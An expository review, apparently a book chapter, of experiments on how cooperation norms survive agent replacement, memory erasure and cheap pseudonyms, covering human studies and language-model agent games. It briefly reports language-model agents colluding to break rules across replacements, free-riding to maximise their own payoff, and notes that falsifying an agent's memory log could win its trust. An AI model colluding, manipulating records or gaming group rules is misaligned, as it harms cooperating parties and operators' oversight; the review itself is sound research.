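In other experiments, all the players are replaced at once and only their advice remains. In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2003), pairs played a game in which both players do best by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Each pair played once, left advice for its successors, and was paid partly according to what those successors earned. Successors coordinated better when they received advice than when they saw only the history of earlier play.

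*Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra, 2006) studied advice passed between generations of players in a public goods game without punishment. Advice led to high contributions when the experimenter read it aloud to the whole new generation. Most of this advice urged players to contribute a lot, and hearing it made them more optimistic about what the others would give. Reading it aloud probably helped because each player then knew that the others had heard it too.

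### Ten generations of language-model agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment on turnover among language-model agents, using models now long outdated. Twelve agents played a game in pairs, in which a donor could give up some of its units and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

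After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the rest. Each newcomer read the survivors' scores and one-sentence strategies, then wrote its own strategy. Strategies carried over in this way, but each generation began with no record of how much any agent had donated before.

Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average, which meant they were cooperating more. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not reliably do so. Even with Claude, cooperation rose in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. As in Gürdal and colleagues' experiment with people, groups that gave little at the start did not recover.

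In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Some increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

The Claude agents hardly ever punished, so few newcomers could have learned the norm by being punished. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the agents' instructions included a warning that others might punish them. But the five runs differed so much that the increase could also be due to chance.

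Cooperation among the Claude agents also developed less strongly when donors could see only one step back. Like image scoring, a single step does not show why a recipient refused to give, so donors lacked the information to judge the refusal.

In this experiment, wealth decided which agents stayed. If a group lets free-riders prosper, they survive and advise the next generation. Operators may create the same pressure when they replace the agents that earn least. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cautions that the experimenter supplies the agents' goal in such experiments, so the results show that language models can sustain a norm but don't show what they would care about without being told.

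### A written norm and a group that keeps its members

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each newcomer read several strategies and wrote its own. A group can instead adopt a single text. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents shared a stock of fish that could regrow. In each round, agents proposed norms and voted on them, and every agent received the winning text word for word in the next round. Agents could also give up some of their own payoff to punish each other.

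The researchers then removed parts of this system. Populations lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither a shared norm nor information about how well others were doing. They lasted 17.6 rounds with only the information and 27.1 with only the shared norm. The written norm therefore helped, but membership never changed, so the experiment did not test whether a newcomer would follow it.

Newcomers may not all follow the norms they read. How long populations lasted depended more on the model than on whether the agents started with altruistic or selfish norms, so a newcomer running on a different model might act differently on the same text. Ye and Steinhardt gave all their agents the norms in writing, but those further trained on bad advice or insecure code broke the norms much more often than agents trained on good examples.

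### Do newcomers adopt the group's expectations?

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, replaced agents in an established group and measured expectations as well as behaviour. Twelve language-model agents played a public goods game in groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round. After every round, each agent privately reported what it thought others typically contributed and ought to contribute. In some versions the agents could discuss what to do, and in some their ratings of each other affected whom they played with later. They could not pay to punish each other.

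After 10 or 20 rounds, the researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose instructions said that 1 or 2 tokens was a normal and fair contribution. Contributions and expectations both fell at first, but the gap between newcomers and incumbents then narrowed. Five rounds after the replacement, the gap had nearly disappeared in groups that received newcomers after round 20, while some of it remained in those that received them after round 10. Groups seem to absorb newcomers better when their norm has been in place longer. Without discussion, the replacement disrupted contributions more than expectations.

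These newcomers may have adopted the group's norms unusually easily because their instructions allowed them to adjust to what the group seemed to expect. Asking agents about their expectations also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model, so the measurement itself helped sustain cooperation.

### Giving a newcomer its predecessor's memory

Software agents can also pass on their experience directly. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents, each with a persona (a fixed description of its character) and a memory that it wrote itself. They swapped either personas or memories between agents and gave them a battery of personality tests. Across 20 pairs, each kind of swap moved the recipient's test results about 60 per cent of the way towards the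 donor's, and memory swaps moved them slightly further.

They also restarted the network after swapping some agents' memories and conversation histories. From its next turn, an agent behaved much like the one whose history it had received. In one case, an active agent received the history of an agent that had fallen silent. It kept its own persona but took no action for the next 24 hours, while an unchanged copy took 49 actions.

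A replacement agent could therefore take over its predecessor's habits without having to learn them. But all the agents ran on the same model, the 20 test pairs shared a single donor with a strongly authoritarian persona, and the researchers measured neither norms nor punishment. It is still unknown whether an inherited memory would make an agent punish free-riders.

### Five ways to pass on a norm

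| Channel | What the newcomer receives | Evidence with actual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Examples of what others do | Muralidharan and colleagues with language models, together with discussion in some versions; Otten and colleagues with people, together with punishment |
| Being punished | A penalty for breaking the norm | Otten and colleagues with people; no separate test here with language models |
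| Written rules and advice | A description of what to do | Vallinder and Hughes with language models; Chaudhuri and colleagues with people |
| Inherited memory | A predecessor's experiences | Alisch and colleagues, for general behaviour only |
| Shared weights | The same trained habits | None that separates weights from the other channels |

Newcomers to a well-behaved group have trouble learning to punish by imitation, because they see everyone contributing and nobody punishing. They may learn to contribute without learning what to do when someone stops. Being punished teaches a newcomer about the penalty, but only after it has broken the norm and another agent has given up some of its own payoff to punish it. A written rule can cover both contributing and punishing from the first round, though an agent may ignore it.

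Inherited memory can pass on a record of past offenders along with the norm. The other channels mostly pass on only the norm, so an agent that offended before the replacement may escape punishment unless an incumbent remembers it.

Agents with the same weights share trained inclinations without being taught, but the effect of those inclinations is hard to isolate. In each of Vallinder and Hughes's runs, all the agents used the same model, and newcomers also read the survivors' advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. The model, as well as the advice, may therefore have contributed to the trend over generations.

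### How many newcomers arrive at once

The number of newcomers who arrive at once should matter a great deal when incumbents have to punish them into compliance. Suppose each newcomer in the four-player game free-rides until it has received five tokens of punishment, then contributes and helps to punish. The amount of punishment each incumbent must give rises steeply with the number of newcomers.

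| Newcomers arriving together | Incumbents | Tokens needed | Cost per incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 15 |

If three newcomers arrived at once, the only incumbent would have to spend 15 tokens on punishment in a round in which it earns 8 from the pot. If they arrived one at a time, no member would have to spend more than 1.7 tokens in a round, because each newcomer would have joined the punishers before the next one came.

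Experiments with people have had similar results. According to Otten and colleagues, Ranehill and colleagues (2014) found that growing groups contributed less when several newcomers entered at once than when they entered in separate rounds. Salmon and Weber (2017) also found that faster entry lowered contributions, and that limiting the number of newcomers or requiring an entry quiz made the drop smaller.

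Groups also need time between arrivals. Otten and colleagues' newcomers adapted within about a round, but some of the language-model newcomers had not fully converged after five. If such a group replaced a third of its members every five rounds, new members would arrive before the previous newcomers had fully adopted the norm, and would have fewer reliable examples to follow.

Gradual replacement can also preserve harmful norms. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that two language-model agents' shared practice of breaking a rule ended when both were replaced, but could return when only one was replaced and the agents still had an incentive to break the rule. Operators should therefore stagger replacements to keep a norm, and replace all the agents at once, without passing on their memories, to end one.

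## Language-model agents with short, long or no memory

An operator can also leave every agent in place and erase only their memories. This is easy to do and study with language models, because an agent's memory of its partners is text in its prompt. A researcher can show the same model its last 80 rounds, its last two or none.

### What a fresh instance keeps

A fresh instance has no record of its partner, but it keeps whatever training put in its weights: a tendency to cooperate or hold back, some knowledge of standard games, and general ideas about fairness and revenge. It also receives any instructions that the operator reuses.

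An agent with no memory of earlier rounds can apply a general rule but cannot pursue a particular offender on its own. For example, a fresh instance can follow the rule "spend one token on anyone who gave less than 10 in the last round" from its first move if its prompt contains the rule and the last round's contributions. But it can keep punishing agent A for cheating in round 3 only if somebody puts that record in its prompt. Otherwise it treats A like anyone else, and A can expect no further punishment from it for that, however long the game lasts.

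The trained tendency of a fresh instance depends heavily on the game and on the wording of its prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four social dilemmas, in some versions without any history. When the models had to answer with only an action, all seven cooperated in at least 87 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but in fewer than 10 per cent of rounds of a trust game. When the prompt asked them to reason first, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to between 3 and 82 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B contributed in every round of a public goods game without reasoning, and in 3 per cent of rounds with it.

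### From no history to 80 rounds

The seven models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-4-Scout-17B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights, except for Llama-4-Scout, where it counts only the weights in use at any one time. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the newest were released in 2025.

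Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 200 for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection, while a player who defected alone got 300 and the other got 0. In the public goods game, each of three players could keep one point or put it in a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points, with a claim of 5 counting as cooperation. Both received the lower claim, but if the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 more points and the higher claimant lost 2. In the trust game, each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, and a player who defected alone got 20.

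The prompt told agents that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, that their partner would later see their choices, and that they should maximise their long-run total. Cooperation can be sustained in this prisoner's dilemma once the probability of another round (δ) reaches 1/2, so agents that remember have ample reason to cooperate.

With no visible history, agents that reasoned first cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. With one visible round, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemma-3-12B rose from 2.7 to 100 per cent, so it must have cooperated almost every time even in the opening round, when there was no history to see. The prompt also told agents how many past rounds they could see. Being told that a record would exist may therefore have raised Gemma's cooperation more than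 reading the record did.

Longer histories often undid the gain. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices by agents that reasoned before acting.

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
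| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined as more rounds became visible in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, which they call the memory curse. Between two visible rounds and 80, the drop ranged from 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the trust game) to 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent with two or more visible rounds. Larger size did not prevent the decline. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest judging by the model names, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation fell sharply in the other three games.

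GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1 to 20.6 per cent, and most of the drop occurred well before 80 visible rounds. The model cooperated 84.9 per cent of the time when it could see three rounds, but only 36.2 per cent when it could see five.

### How a feud outlasts its cause

The models choose with some randomness, so an agent occasionally defects for no good reason. Its partner retaliates, which adds another defection to the record. Each agent then sees a history of defection and keeps adding to it by defecting in reply.

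A few extra rounds of memory could make a feud between agents last much longer. Suppose two agents each cooperate whenever they see no defection in the rounds they remember, and half the time when they do see one. During a feud, both cooperate in one round out of four on average, and the feud ends once every round they remember is free of defection. This takes an average of 20 rounds if they remember two rounds, 84 if they remember three, and 1,364 if they remember five, which is longer than the whole game. Real models don't follow such an exact rule, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed at about the same point.

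The agents' written reasoning fits this account. When Gemma-3-12B could see two past rounds of the trust game, it at one point switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. When it could see 80, it wrote that its partner always defected and that it would keep defecting too. In the public goods game with 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it would contribute only after both other players had contributed together. The other players were copies of the same model, so if all three adopted this condition, none would ever start contributing.

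Forgetting can therefore help by ending feuds, much as Ellison's random signal does among strangers. Erasing both agents' records at once should work better than showing each agent fewer rounds, because a short window drops old defections while the agents are still adding new ones. Liu and colleagues varied only the number of rounds shown, so they did not test this. They cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which people also cooperated less when they had very long records of past play.

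### Bad memories or long prompts?

Language models sometimes handle long inputs poorly, so prompt length alone could have caused the decline. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones of mutual cooperation. The second-to-last column below shows the results when only the two latest rounds were real.

| Model | Two real rounds, nothing else | Two real rounds and 78 invented ones | 80 real rounds |
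|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 87.9% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 34.8% |

Prompt length cannot explain the difference between the last two columns, so the difference must come from the content of the record. The invented rounds also did more than remove bad memories, since all five models cooperated more with a false record of cooperation than with no older record. Anyone able to edit an agent's log could therefore gain its trust. When half of the 80 rounds were real, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate was already back down to 11.6 per cent.

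Written reasoning reduced cooperation in most cases. With 80 visible rounds, asking agents for only an action raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in four and left seven unchanged. The largest increase was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents that reason write more about past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed in 53 per cent of rounds when it reasoned and in none when it did not.

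The type of reasoning seems to matter too. As the visible history grew, the models used fewer words about trust and mutual benefit, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. This is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that is about to cooperate will tend to write about cooperation. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for looking ahead to later rounds. With 80 visible rounds, this training raised its cooperation from 50 to 99.9 per cent in that game, from 85 to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 in the trust game and from 17 to 96 in the traveller's dilemma.

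The training also changed the model's behaviour in games outside the training data, which suggests that it learned more than which action to choose. But 98 per cent of the forward-looking reasoning ended in a decision to contribute, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. Every partner in these games was a copy of the same model, and they cooperated almost perfectly, so the results do not show whether the retrained model would still retaliate against a defector. If it would not, the training ended the feuds by stopping the model from punishing defection.

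### When only one side forgets

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the short memory cooperated more than its partner in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds and its partner in 4 per cent. So erasing one agent's memory does not end a feud, because its partner still refuses most of its offers.

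In the three-player public goods game, the results depended on the model. One GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory contributed in 38 per cent of rounds, while the two long-memory agents playing with it contributed in 5 per cent. But groups of Llama-4-Scout agents with mixed memories contributed in about 90 per cent of rounds, more than groups with only short memories (83 per cent) or only long ones (46 per cent). Liu and colleagues describe distrust as spreading from the agents that remember, but Llama-4-Scout is a clear exception.

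### Models that prefer rewards to punishment

In all these games, an agent could punish only by refusing to cooperate, which easily turns into a feud. Costly punishment lets an agent target one offender and then stop, so it might work better for language models if they use it well.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of either group could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, agents had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on other members, and each token spent either raised a member's payoff by one or lowered it by three. The agents saw the last five rounds, but their identifying numbers changed every round, so they could not track an offender from one round to the next. The table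 compares the agents with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Two of its rows, o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning, each come from a single run.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
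| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Enforcing a norm takes more tokens with rewards than with punishment. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. The other six could more than cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, and nobody has to spend anything on punishment while everyone contributes. To achieve the same with rewards, each contributor would have to receive 16 tokens more than a free-rider in every round, so each agent would have to give away most of its extra 20.

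The o-series models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, contributed less than the others. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, and some of its explanations were that free-riding maximised its own payoff. But o3-mini, when set to high reasoning, punished almost as often as it rewarded. Its average contribution should have produced about 47.5 tokens per agent each round, but the agents ended up with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the missing tokens, about ten per agent.

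### Punishment that did not raise contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran ten rounds of the standard public goods game, in which four players contribute to a common pot. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player. The agents ran on six Qwen 2.5 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

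Poorly targeted punishment explains some of this. At three of the model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), agents that contributed more received more punishment. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on punishing in the next, so this was not revenge for earlier penalties. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference either.

The largest model targeted punishment better than the smaller models, giving low contributors about a quarter of a point more for each token they held back. If each point removed three tokens, an agent that held back a token gained 0.6 tokens but lost about 0.75 on average, so contributing was the better choice. The agents still did not respond to the penalties, and final contributions were 7.5 tokens with punishment and 8.0 without.

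According to Teo, the models recognise the type of game, settle on a contribution level they associate with it, and stay there. People's contributions decline over ten rounds without punishment, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but did not defect in a round that the prompt labelled as the last. An agent like this would lose little from a memory wipe because it hardly uses its memory. More capable models may behave differently. Teo cites Affonso's (2026) benchmark of 25 models, in which models did defect in the final round.

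The aim of the punishment is the least reliable part of Teo's results. It changed with the wording of the prompt, and the software counted answers it could not parse as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than reported.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly everything in a group with sanctions, while Qwen 2.5 contributed less when it could punish. This may be because Qwen agents could only punish, while Llama agents could also reward. But Llama might have contributed as much without sanctions. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, which had no sanctions, it contributed in at least 99.8 per cent of rounds whenever it could see any history. High contributions in a group with sanctions are therefore poor evidence that the sanctions caused them.

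### Rules that agents vote for and rules that a search finds

Agents that punish badly on their own might do better with a written rule. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compares two ways of writing one, using GPT-OSS-120B throughout. Six agents played a public goods game with 10 tokens each per round, a multiplier of 1.5 and the usual price for punishment. An overseer removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, for a total of four over 40 rounds. In some runs, the agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. In others, they received rules from an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and kept the versions that scored best.

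Across this game and two others, none of the 30 groups that deliberated proposed that agents pay to punish one another. In 29 of them, the agents instead adopted administrative penalties, such as an automatic deduction from anyone who contributed too little, but the simulation did not carry out these deductions. The search, by contrast, produced three short rules for the public goods game: contribute all 10 tokens, announce this every round, and spend one token to punish a player who gave less than 10 in the previous round.

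The punishment threatened in the last rule is large enough to deter free-riding. With six players, a free-rider gains 7.5 tokens, and three punishers spending one token each take away nine. A fresh instance could also apply the rule immediately, since it only needs to see the previous round.

Niranjani and colleagues attribute the difference to self-governing agents' reluctance to make rules against their own members. A simpler explanation may be that the prompts differed. The instructions for the search listed punishment as an available action, with its price, whereas the request for amendments gave agents the current rules and a summary of results. The overseer also gave agents a reason to dislike punishing, because paying for it moved them closer to being the poorest. All the agents ran on one model, so the reluctance may be specific to that model.

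The groups with rules from the search did much better, averaging 0.74 of the wealth that full cooperation over all 40 rounds would have brought, compared with 0.56 for groups that deliberated and 0.48 for groups without rules. Because the overseer removes agents along the way, the maximum was 0.75, and a group that never contributed or punished would have reached 0.50, slightly more than the groups without rules did.

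Punishment is a likely reason. Niranjani and colleagues report that there was none in any run of this game, but their scores include a deduction for punishment, and these scores imply that groups without rules spent about 2 per cent of their tokens on it. The same calculation gives almost zero for the groups with rules from the search. Either the threat of punishment was enough to deter free-riding, or the agents obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens and would have done so without a rule on punishment. Testing this would require running the game again without that rule.

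Agents can keep obeying a written rule after it becomes harmful. When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, agents with the same three rules kept contributing and scored lowest. Deliberating groups adapted and scored highest.

### Cooperation by default in newer models

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A company might run these models in large numbers, but they are not the most capable ones, and the versions of Qwen and Grok did not reason before answering. Six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot fell short of 120, they lost their savings with a known probability. The game had no punishment stage, but everyone could see what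 each player had given, so an agent could respond to free-riders by withholding its own contributions.

Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. The researchers also placed a model among five scripted players that never gave anything, which put the target out of reach. The model's best response was then to give nothing, but no model did so consistently.

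A default like this survives a memory wipe because it does not depend on what the partners did, but for the same reason it deters nobody. Within any one group, whoever gave less earned more, unless everyone was certain to lose everything. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when agents copy those that earn more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least took over and groups met the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, a model that gave exactly its fair share prevailed at moderate and high risk.

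## Escaping punishment under a new identity

A whitewashing agent returns under a new name with its memory intact, while its bad record stays with the old name. This differs from forgetting because the offender chooses what is lost. A log that loses entries at random loses good records along with bad ones, whereas an agent that can change its name keeps a good record and drops a bad one. As a result, other agents can reward it but cannot punish it.

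### What a new name has to cost

In a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0, agent A gains one point by defecting against a cooperator. If A can then freely take a new name, and each new partner trusts strangers, A can defect in every round and earn 3 points each time instead of 2. This strategy is called whitewashing. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, so A expects 15 points from whitewashing and 10 from cooperating. A longer game would help deter defection if A had to keep its name, but when A can change it, every extra round adds another point to the advantage of whitewashing.

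A group can restore deterrence by distrusting newcomers. Suppose established agents and newcomers defect against each other for a set number of rounds, so that a newcomer earns 1 point a round instead of 2. If this lasts one round, A expects to lose 0.8 points after defecting and changing its name, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the game ends first. That is less than the 1 point it gained, so A still does better to defect. If it lasts two rounds, A expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points, so it does better to cooperate and keep its name.

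Honest newcomers have to go through the same two rounds because nobody can tell them from returning offenders. Each loses a point in its first round and another in its second, if there is one. On average, that is 1.8 of the 10 points it could otherwise expect. An operator also takes this loss when it replaces a faulty agent with a better one under a new name.

The calculation assumes that established agents rarely meet newcomers. If newcomers replaced a fifth of the members after every round, established agents would often defect against newcomers and earn only 1 point. An established name would then be worth less, and no number of these rounds would quite deter A.

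### Making newcomers pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a better-designed form of distrust in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, newcomers replace a fixed share α of a large population after each round. Members meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma, with each payoff above reduced by one point. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but members can take a new name for free between rounds and then look exactly like real newcomers. Members also occasionally defect when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse.

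Cooperation is easy to sustain when members can't change their names. Each member cooperates with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round, and the group's only losses come from mistakes. If new names are free, an offender can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Members could still deter defection by all defecting permanently after anyone defects, but then a single mistake would end cooperation, as it does among the strangers in Kandori's model.

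Friedman and Resnick propose a convention that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets an established member in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established member sometimes defects. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established members in good standing. Others always defect against anyone who breaks these rules and keeps the same name, so a rule-breaker does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

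How often established members must collect the dues depends on turnover. Take α = 0.2, so that a member stays for another round with a probability of 0.8, and ignore mistakes. Let *d* be the probability that established members collect dues in a given round. If A defects and returns under a new name, it meets an established member with a probability of 0.8 and loses 2 points when that member collects. With a probability of 0.2 it meets another newcomer, and misses the 1 point it could have gained by collecting dues itself. The expected loss is therefore

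0.8 × *d* × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.44*d*,

which reaches 1 when *d* is about 0.69.

An honest newcomer loses 1.1 points on average in its first round and recovers about half of that later by collecting dues from others. Its net loss of 0.56 points is much less than it would lose under mutual defection. In general, the population achieves a share 1 − α/(2 − α) of the gain from full cooperation, where α is the fraction of members who leave each round. The share is 89 per cent if a fifth leave each round and 99.5 per cent if one in a hundred does. The loss from dues is therefore small in a stable group but considerable where operators often replace their agents.

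Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which established members defect against cooperating newcomers, if names are free, turnover is below 30 per cent a round and the population is large relative to its error rate. Their proof relies on the fact that an established name must be worth enough more than a new one to deter members from defecting and starting again. Defecting against a cooperating newcomer creates this difference with the smallest combined loss. Compared with mutual cooperation, the newcomer loses 2 points and the established member gains 1, which opens a gap of 3 points while the pair loses only 1. Mutual defection loses the pair 2 points and opens no gap.

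The restriction to large populations matters because a small team of agents can trust newcomers more readily than an open market can. A group could choose to demand dues from newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected. If each of ten members defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, about 90 per cent of rounds pass without a defection, and newcomers would seldom owe dues. In a group of a thousand with the same error rate, fewer than one round in 20,000 is free of defections, so newcomers would almost always owe them.

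Online communities arrived at similar conventions without any theory. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to established buyers at once. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

### Paying for a name, or having only one

A group can also charge for names directly. If an offender has a 0.8 chance of playing another round, a fee of more than 1.25 points outweighs the point it gained by defecting. Unlike the dues, a fee need not waste anything, because the group can divide it among its members. But Friedman and Resnick point out that members might then stay just to collect their shares, and that anyone who expects to leave soon would pay more than they got back.

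If the group does not share out the money, the fee keeps some people away. In Friedman and Resnick's example, members have a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each round (α = 0.1), so they stay for ten rounds on average and gain 10 points if everyone cooperates. One unit of money is worth one point to poor members and a hundredth of a point to rich ones. A rich member who defects has a 90 per cent chance of returning and paying again, so deterring it takes a fee of at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111 units. No poor member would pay 111 units to gain 10 points, and any fee low enough for the poor is too low to stop the rich from defecting.

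Friedman and Resnick therefore prefer identifiers that cannot be replaced. A trusted intermediary issues each person a single identifier for a given arena, such as one auction site, without revealing whose it is. Members cooperate with newcomers who hold such an identifier and defect against anyone using an ordinary name. Holding one is voluntary, but declining gives others good reason for suspicion. Cooperation returns to the level possible with permanent names, and newcomers with these identifiers don't have to accept defection before others cooperate with them.

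An intermediary can certify one identifier per person without knowing which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain this cryptographic method, called a blind signature, using an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the applicant can then show as proof. A member can therefore be anonymous and still have only one record.

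Someone could still get several identifiers under this scheme by borrowing other people's true identities, and an intermediary could guess who owns a name from when it first appears. A wider arena makes a bad record follow its owner further, but it also lets others connect more of what the owner does. For software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because an operator could escape a record tied to one agent by starting another.

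### Which reciprocal strategies survive whitewashers

Friedman and Resnick asked what a population can sustain if everyone follows a convention. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked which strategies survive when the more successful ones spread. In their model, whitewashers always defect and change their names after every round.

Tit-for-tat fails because it cooperates with strangers, and it still fails if it cooperates with them only with some probability *p*. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. A whitewasher among players using this strategy then earns 1 + 2*p* points a round, while the players earn 1 + *p* with each other. At *p* = 0.5, that is 2 points against 1.5. The whitewasher earns more at every *p* above zero, however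 likely another round is.

Random distrust does so badly because reciprocators also apply it to each other. If one cooperates in the first round and the other defects, each then copies the other's last move, and they take turns defecting for the rest of the game. Friedman and Resnick's convention avoids this retaliation because everyone accepts that an established member may defect against a newcomer. With these payoffs, the distrustful version of tit-for-tat can establish itself among whitewashers only if more than half of its encounters are with players using the same strategy.

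Deducting points for each new name changes the outcome. Feldman and Chuang show that tit-for-tat withstands these whitewashers if the deduction exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the continuation probability, which is the 1.25 points worked out above. If the deduction is more than 2 points, even a habitual defector does better to keep its old name and accept the retaliation.

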